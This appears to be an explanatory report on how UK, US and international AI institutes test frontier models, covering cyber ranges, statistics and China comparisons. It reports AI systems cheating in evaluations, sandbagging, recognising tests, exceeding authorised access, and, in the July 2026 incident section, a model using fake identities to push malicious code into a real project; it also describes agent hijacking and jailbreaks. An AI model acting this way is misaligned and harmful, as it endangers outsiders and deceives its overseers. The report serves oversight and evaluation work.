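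Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that the IPCC's consensus procedure had left it open to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates of risk. They expected a similar body for AI to face the same problem, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the dangers of their systems. If they're right, alarming statements from such a body would deserve more trust than usual because they were issued despite the pressure, while reassuring ones would deserve less because the pressure alone might explain them.

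## How the UK institute tests a model and reports the result

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra, a new OpenAI model, had broken into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. It succeeded in all 12 runs without human help. To get that result, the institute needed OpenAI's permission, five months to build the network and four days to run the tests.

### Access by agreement

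UK AISI gets advanced models through voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, as Shepparton News reported. UK AISI's blog lists collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities. These arrangements can let the institute test models before deployment and switch off the company's filters against misuse. The institute needs no permission to test open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but it has consistently found them less capable than the best closed models.

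Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised to put some of this into law. According to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, the party's manifesto pledged binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, had also spoken of a statutory code that would require companies to share their test data.

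British law still does not require developers to give UK AISI access to their models. In July 2025 a parliamentarian asked whether the institute would get statutory powers. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records the minister Feryal Clark's answer that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd gave a similar answer that October to a question about binding regulatory functions, also recorded on Parallel Parliament. The government's legislative programme of 13 May 2026 contained 37 bills, by the count in Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) reports that none of them was a general AI bill.

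The government gave the institute's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, an initial £100 million. By May 2024 the institute's technical team had more than 30 researchers. By February 2026 the institute and its partners had also put together £27 million for outside research on alignment, the problem of making models reliably act as their developers intend.

### Choosing the risks and designing the tests

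UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers six areas: models' cyber skills, their abilities in chemistry and biology, how well they work autonomously, the abilities they would need to escape human control, the strength of companies' safeguards, and effects on society, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

Within each area, the testers choose between tests that are easy to run and tests that are more realistic. Question sets that a computer can mark take little effort, so the institute can run them on every new model, but they measure knowledge more than action. Longer written tasks, such as drafting a laboratory procedure, need more careful marking. In agent tasks, the model works through a simulated environment on its own for hours. The most direct method is a *human uplift study*, in which some people get a model, others get only the internet, and researchers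 compare how well the two groups do.

Most scores need a human baseline to be meaningful. The institute wrote more than 280 private, open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry and gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, who scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The testers usually repeat each task ten times because a model's answers vary between attempts.

Companies put filters around their public models to block dangerous requests, and testers learn little about a model's underlying ability from a blocked request. The institute therefore has the filters switched off when it tests maximum capability, and tests them separately by having experts try to get past them. In the Trends Report, it compared two models released six months apart and found that experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the later model's safeguards for certain malicious requests.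 It also found weaknesses in every system it tested.

Someone deciding how much to worry about a public chatbot needs both kinds of result. A capability test with the filters off indicates what an attacker could do after getting past them, or with a stolen copy of the model, but not how hard it would be to get past the filters or steal the model.

### What the Trends Report found

The main numbers in the Trends Report are for the best models at each date:

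| Measure | Earlier result | Result in the Trends Report |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks completed | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% (2025) |
| Length of cyber task completed half the time, in human working time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Hour-long software tasks completed | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Biology questions, compared with experts | 40% below (2022) | Up to 60% above (2025) |
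| Success in tests of self-replication skills | 5% (2023) | 60% (2025) |

The comparison with experts is easy to misread because the 60% is relative to a baseline of 38%. The best model scored about 61%, so it missed almost four in ten marks on a test that the institute had designed to be hard.

In one of the uplift studies, people without a science background had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable protocol for a virology experiment with a frontier model than with the internet alone. The range was 2.8 to 7.9, which is a 95% interval if the institute followed the usual convention. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded (odds of 1 to 4), 4.7 times those odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with the model. The effect is large, but writing a protocol is only one stage of an experiment, and the harder stages take place in a laboratory.

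The institute presented these findings to show trends, not to compare developers, and warned readers not to treat the numbers as a forecast. Many of its charts plot the best result so far, so their lines cannot fall.

The Trends Report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. By February 2026, UK AISI had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newer estimate counts tasks that models complete 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes). The November estimate was eight months at both 50% and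 80% reliability, so the stricter standard doesn't explain the change.

Models improved just as quickly on expert-level cyber tasks. No model could complete one before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. In July 2026 the institute estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It has published these updates as separate posts and has not yet issued a second Trends Report.

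### The simulated company networks of 2026

A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which testers can measure a whole attack instead of a single skill. In April 2026 the institute used one called The Last Ones to test Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had just announced. The range simulates a small company's network and divides the attack into 32 steps. The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

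UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model finished all 32 steps of the network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, making it the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. The network had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but they couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

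A month later the institute tested a newer version of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that it solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The new version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10. The institute was running out of tests that could distinguish the best models.

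Zero Energy was meant to fix that. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the testers planted a weak route for models to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy. They told the models to gain administrator control over the research part of the network, but not how to do it.

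UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

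Some news coverage contrasted those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that this compares passing a test with building one. Nobody has published how long a skilled human team would need to pass it.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the testers' many caveats about the result. They had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. One standard Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. The testers had also made a setup mistake that let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although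 without any login details.

The result is good evidence that the models can take over a fairly well-secured network from a foothold, but that error makes it much weaker evidence that they can get the foothold. The institute plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

### From the result to the public

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published its own safety document for the model on 17 November. The institute's account became public two weeks later, on 1 December.

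OpenAI told the *Guardian* that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help and extra vetting for customers who wanted broader access. OpenAI had also run its own tests, so it isn't clear how much the British test influenced those measures. The institute said its results supported the company's risk rating.

Before the institute publishes a capability result, its staff read the run transcripts to check that cheating hasn't inflated the score. They withhold the details of high-risk tasks, because a precise description could help an attacker or end up in the next model's training data. They also choose which tests to write about. Most of the numbers in the Trends Report are aggregates, and the institute has said that it left out some of its methods and results. A reader can therefore partly check a published result, but can't tell how many unpublished tests would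 have given a different impression.

### What twelve successes in twelve runs support

A perfect score doesn't show that a model always succeeds. If its true success rate on the test is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in *n* independent runs is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The lowest value that survives is the one for which *pⁿ* = 0.05, which gives

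lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

For ten successes in ten runs, the lower bound on the true success rate is about 74%. A model with a true success rate of 74% would succeed in all ten runs about one time in twenty, and a less reliable model would do so less often. A claim of 95% reliability requires 59 successes in a row.

The same reasoning, with a slightly longer calculation, gives a bound for imperfect scores:

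| Model and range | Runs solved | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, The Last Ones (April) | 3 of 10 | 9% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, The Last Ones (May) | 6 of 10 | 30% |
| Newer Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower (May) | 3 of 10 | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy (December) | 11 of 11 | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy (December) | 12 of 12 | 78% |

The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded 6 times on The Last Ones, up from 3 for the older version, but if the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about 18% of the time. Solving Cooling Tower was better evidence of progress. A model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, so a short run of failures is weak evidence that a model is harmless.

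The bound covers only the luck of the draw within one test. It leaves out a good deal:

- **Other networks.** All 12 runs took place on the same network. Another 1,000 would raise the bound to almost 100% without showing how the model would do against a hospital or a bank.
- **Errors common to every run.** The setup mistake helped the model each time, and repetition doesn't average it away.
- **Defenders and safeguards.** The success rate with either in place could be far lower.
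- **The interrupted run.** If GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run counted as a failure, its bound would fall from 76% to 66%.
- **Links between runs.** The formula assumes that one run can't affect another. In a different test that July, an agent left public messages and reusable accounts on the internet, and later agents found and used them. Internet access was off for Zero Energy, which closed that route.

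### Why a test can mislead

Many of the known problems make models look weaker than they are. Testers have to draw out a model's best performance, which they call *elicitation*, and a small budget or clumsy software can hide an ability. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its limit of 100 million tokens. The institute's Trends Report found that, on a public set of software tasks in late 2024, the best outside software for running a model as an agent raised success by almost 40% over a minimal setup. The institute has found that raising the limit on computing power changes how fast the whole field appears to be progressing. For these reasons, it called the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling" and noted that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompting.

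A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. By December 2025 the institute had found that models could sometimes do this when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. To do so, a model would first need to recognise that it was being tested, and some models can. In an experiment the institute described in April 2026, an AI agent inside one of its sealed test environments worked out the organisation's name and the identity of a human operator.

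Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, because a model that finds the answer by a forbidden shortcut may lack the skill being tested. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, reported that every model checked sometimes tried to cheat in the institute's cyber tests. They commonly searched the internet for solutions or probed the marking software. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counted five models and gave a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Asking the models about their cheating was little help, because they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either.

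The institute said that, as far as it knew, no model had cheated successfully in its published results. That assurance depends on staff having enough time to read transcripts, and they expect cheating to become harder to spot. METR, an American non-profit that also tests frontier models, had already found that cheating significantly affected its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Artificial test conditions can make a model look more or less capable than it is. Testing on a network without defenders overstates a model's ability to attack. Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before the industrial equipment. The result therefore looked like weakness at attacking industrial equipment, a skill the test had barely measured.

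### The July 2026 incident

The post on cheating described a warning sign that the institute was too slow to act on. Staff had accidentally set an impossible cyber test, and in trying to get round the problem, the model went as far as running code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's own testing systems. The attempt failed, and the institute tightened the security of those systems but continued to give models open internet access in cyber tests.

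Between 25 and 28 July, days after the post appeared, models in another cyber test acted against people who had nothing to do with it. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in their 44 runs.

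In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on the vigilance of people outside the institute.

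The institute also accepted part of the blame. Staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' misuse filters, both common practice in such tests, and had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The test also had no live monitoring. The institute's general security team noticed odd traffic leaving the system on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

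The institute described this as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". That description is generous, since nobody had designed the test to look for such behaviour and a security alarm revealed it. Still, the report is unusually frank for a government body, and it contains enough detail for critics to use against the institute. This frankness is some reason to trust the institute's other results, though perhaps not a strong one, because keeping quiet would have been risky. The malicious code was on a public website, a maintainer had already rejected it, and the institute had to notify GitHub, the company that hosts the project.

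The institute said in August that it intended to arrange an outside review with METR, which would be better evidence than its own candour. In the meantime, it promised to monitor tests in real time, check that tasks were solvable, and require a reason for any internet access.

On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate investigations of the model's behaviour. UK AISI (2026) said that secure test environments should prevent harm however a model behaves, but that the behaviour still needed an explanation because companies increasingly let models work unsupervised for long periods. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine Mythos 5 runs.

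In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for the institute whether the model's behaviour could be excused by a belief that the whole situation was a simulation. They rebuilt the situation artificially and ran the model again. It often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning includes the belief that nothing is real.

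The two investigations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they differed on why newer models behaved better. One possible explanation is better training, which would be good news. The other is that the newer models were more aware of being tested, in which case their good behaviour in a simulation is much weaker evidence of what they would do on the open internet.

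## How the US centre tests models and compares them with Chinese ones

The US centre tests many American models but publishes very little about them. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations under agreements with developers, some on models the companies had not yet released. Most of its detailed public results concern Chinese models, which anyone can download.

### Confidential tests of American models

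The centre signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then renegotiated its older partnerships to fit President Trump's AI Action Plan and instructions from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

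The agreements let government staff test a model before and after release and do research with the developer. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, for the same reason that UK AISI asks for them. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, and they give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. NIST did not describe these tests. When testers need secret knowledge to mark a model's answers, for example about nuclear weapons, the questions, answers and score may also be secret.

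This arrangement lets companies fix problems before release and lets officials learn how American models compare with foreign ones. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the May agreements and called the centre the "right institutional home" for such work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. The public gets much less from it, since the figure of 40 evaluations doesn't show which models had problems or whether any developer changed a product as a result. Outsiders have almost nothing to examine apart from a few joint tests with the British institute.

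### Public tests of Chinese models

The centre published its first big public evaluation in September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

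The gaps in security were larger. In *agent hijacking*, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make the agent work for them. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on American frontier models. With a common *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

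In April 2026 the centre tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek reported scores about level with those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI, as the centre then called itself, found the model closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. This time the Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only comparable American model.

Two months later another Chinese company, Z.ai, released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) described it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. These are some of the scores, in percent:

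| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (turning known browser flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive (285 hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software faults) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
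| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The Chinese models nearly match the American ones in science and mathematics, where every model scores above 90%. They fall well behind on the cyber tests and on PortBench.

The security results were mixed. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it resisted longer than other open-weight models when the centre's software tailored attacks to each one. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack without stating a bad purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its refusals, so these results measure only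 how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four weeks after the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company considered the new model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. The centre has since published an evaluation of GLM-5.3. In Z.ai's own tests, reported by KrASIA, the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and verify flaws without building a full attack, Z.ai put its model slightly ahead, at 84.5% to 83.8%.

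### How many months behind?

The centre borrows a method from school testing called *item response theory*. If a group of students sits many exams, a statistician can estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The centre treats models as the students and uses this formula:

chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty. The centre then converts ability to a points scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

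DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

The centre calculates the lag in months by plotting each country's record-setting models by release date and fitting a straight line through each set. The lag is the horizontal distance between the lines, or roughly the age of the American model that a new Chinese one matches. GLM-5.2 scored similarly overall to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. On cyber tasks, it scored similarly to Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

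The statistical error in the lag is fairly small. V4 Pro's score has a margin of 28 points either way. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the leading American models gained roughly 200 points in the six months between its release in August 2025 and the release of Opus 4.6. At that pace, 28 points is less than a month of progress.

The choice of tests makes a much bigger difference. DeepSeek's selection suggested a lag of two months, and the centre's suggested eight. Developers have a reason to report the tests their model does well on, and the centre says it committed to its set before seeing the results. But the centre's set also changes. The calculation for V4 Pro used 16 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The calculation for GLM-5.2 used 15 benchmarks and did not include that test. The two reports therefore don't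 establish that China narrowed the gap from eight months to six.

Counting from release dates may also understate the gap between the best models inside the laboratories. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to wait months. But the gap between public models matters more to someone worried about what criminals can download today.

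### Scoring agreement with the Chinese state

The 2025 evaluation also measured how often models repeated the positions of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives" as the American ones.

CAISI defined a "CCP alignment score" in its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Testers ask a model questions from a fixed set, each with associated Chinese Communist Party talking points, and calculate the average percentage of those points that its answers agree with. For example, an answer that agrees with one of four talking points scores 25%. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and lower still in Spanish and Arabic.

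The difference between languages matters because a company that tested the model only in English would miss most of the problem. The centre treats the score as a measure of censorship, but a model that refused to discuss a topic might agree with no talking points and so look uncensored. The score also depends on who wrote the list of talking points. Neither evaluation tested how readily models repeat the American government's positions, so the scores can't show whether Chinese models are unusually deferential to governments in general or only to their own.

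### The objection that measurement serves policy

The centre's critics can point to the AI Action Plan, which directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) said the centre's focus areas include tracking "strategic competition between the U.S. and China on AI" and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI. When the first DeepSeek results came out, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The assessment of GLM-5.2 also includes Z.ai's revenue and stock market value, which have no bearing on whether the model is safe.

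An agency can mislead people without falsifying any scores if it publishes only some of its results. Suppose it tests ten American and ten Chinese models, finds serious flaws in four of each, and publishes only the Chinese results. The published results are accurate, but readers will think the flaws are specific to Chinese models.

The test conditions can also skew the comparison. When the centre tested refusals and hijacking for the GLM-5.2 assessment, the American models ran with all the filters their developers put around the public versions, while the Chinese models ran without added filters, as they would on a customer's own server. This is realistic for a customer choosing between the two, but it mixes the effect of a model's nationality with the effect of how its developer distributes it. Testing an American open-weight model the same way would help separate these effects, but all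 the American models in this part of the assessment were closed.

The best reply to a charge of bias is that the centre describes its tests in enough detail for others to repeat many of them. It names the benchmarks, the computing budgets and the software that runs the agents. It downloaded the Chinese models' weights, used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of the developers' scores to check that it had set the models up properly. For the mathematics tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment, it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised scores by 5–10%, which an agency trying to make the model look bad could have left out.

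The centre has also published results that don't suit Lutnick's message, such as V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. This is decent evidence that nobody fixed the results in advance, but it doesn't make up for the missing information about American models.

### What outsiders have checked

Outside rankings of GLM-5.2 are broadly consistent with the centre's findings. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis also placed it first among open-weight models but behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

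eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes narrower tests by two security companies. Semgrep tested whether models could spot a common flaw that lets users open other people's records. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, ahead of two setups of Anthropic's Claude Code at 37% and 28%. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53–61%. In a test by Graphistry, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 challenges. These results are consistent with GLM-5.2 being good at cyber tasks but not the best, though neither company repeated the centre's tests.

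The best outside evidence on GLM-5.3 comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute reported on 30 October that the model was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at writing attack code. Z.ai's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 is about 2.5 times the centre's score for GLM-5.2. This ratio is rough because the setups may differ, but it is consistent with the Japanese result.

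The main dispute is between the centre and the developers. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but the centre, citing PortBench, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. PortBench is private, so developers can't train on the answers as they could with a public test, but Z.ai can't check the result.

V4 Pro's case is similar. The centre highlighted three tests on which the model did worse than expected from DeepSeek's figures: PortBench, the restricted version of ARC-AGI-2, and CTF-Archive. Only CTF-Archive is public, and the centre estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a subset of the puzzles. Outsiders can therefore repeat much of the centre's work, but not the parts that would do most to settle the argument.

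### Guidance on measurement

The centre also writes guidance for other testers. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST AI 800-2, a draft on tests that a computer can run and mark. NIST AI 800-4 draws on workshops and a literature review to describe current practices and open problems in monitoring AI systems after release. Monitoring matters because users will try things that no tester thought of. The newest draft, NIST SP 2400-801, covers uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a model. NIST is taking comments on it until 22 February 2027.

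NIST AI 800-3 is about statistics. According to Executive Gov, the document distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on one fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one number without deciding which they mean.

Suppose a model tries each of a benchmark's 50 questions ten times. It gets 25 right every time and the other 25 wrong every time, so its score is 50%. How uncertain is that score?

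- **For these 50 questions**, there is hardly any uncertainty. If the testers ran the benchmark again tomorrow, the model would almost certainly score 50% again.
- **For similar questions in general**, the 50 questions are only a sample. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 36% to 64%.
- **A careless evaluator** might count 500 independent answers and calculate √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2 points. The resulting range, 46% to 54%, is too wide for the first purpose and much too narrow for the second.

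More attempts at the same questions wouldn't narrow the second range. The evaluator would need more questions.

In practice, AI models solve some questions only some of the time. For such cases, NIST AI 800-3 recommends considering *generalized linear mixed models*, which estimate how much questions differ in difficulty and separate that from random variation between attempts. These statistical models can measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages if the evaluator specifies them correctly. The centre's formula for ability and difficulty is closely related to them.

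The same arithmetic applies to the centre's own results. The centre gives GLM-5.2's score on CTF-Archive as 39.3%, plus or minus 2.9. With 285 puzzles, √(0.393 × 0.607 / 285) is also about 2.9 points, so the published margin matches the standard error from treating the puzzles as a sample. Opus 4.8 scored 9.1 points higher, with a margin of 3.0 on its own score. The standard error of the difference is about 4.2 points, so the gap is just over two standard errors, barely enough to rule out luck by the usual standard. Both models attempted the same puzzles, so a puzzle-by-puzzle comparison would probably give a firmer answer.

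### Who directs the centre

The White House has become more involved in running the centre, which still formally belongs to the Commerce Department. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarised an October 2026 report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The three would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

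In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. The administration had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

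According to the same report, the centre had stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress had begun asking why. The stop was partial or temporary, because NIST now lists the draft on uplift and a guide to handling incidents during AI training and testing, both under the centre's newest name.

Critics fear that political staff could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence, and $10 million is very little for its work. The risk of interference is greater for the confidential tests. If someone softened a published result about GLM-5.2, a rival laboratory could download the model, run CTF-Archive and notice the difference. Nobody outside the government and the developer could check a classified test of an unreleased American model in this way.

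## How the international network agrees on test methods

The network of national institutes has no power over AI companies or its own members, so it can't demand a model, order a test or overrule a result. Its members can only agree on how to test, so that scores from Singapore and London are roughly comparable. Comparable scores are hard to achieve. In 2024, three institutes gave one model the same school mathematics questions, and their scores differed by more than five percentage points.

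### From the Seoul statement to the Seoul meeting

The network grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which governments released at a summit on 21 May 2024. The institutes launched the network in San Francisco that November. Shortly before, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) had advised the members to seek consensus on safety frameworks, the rules AI companies set themselves for handling dangerous models. The members issued a joint statement on risk assessment at the launch, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, but since then they have worked mainly on testing.

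The members confirmed that choice in San Diego in December 2025, at a meeting hosted by the US centre. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the network dropped "safety" from its name and the UK became its coordinator. The network still has its ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes.

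### Three institutes, one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in October and November 2024 to compare their test methods. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Because they weren't trying to rank models, they could use public question sets that were already too easy to separate the best ones.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore first scored 89.9%, while the final British and American scores were 94.8% and 96.4%. The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) traced the gap to how the software extracted the answer from the model's text and to its limit on response length. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

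The gap on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, came instead from how each team prompted the model. The British team gave it basic instructions and scored 73.3 out of 100. Singapore added four worked examples and scored 77.5. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step, spent longer refining the prompt, and scored 82.7. No team had made a mistake, but the American score is closer to what the model can do with expert help, and the British one to what a casual user would get, so readers need to know which of the two a report is meant to measure.

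### Ten languages

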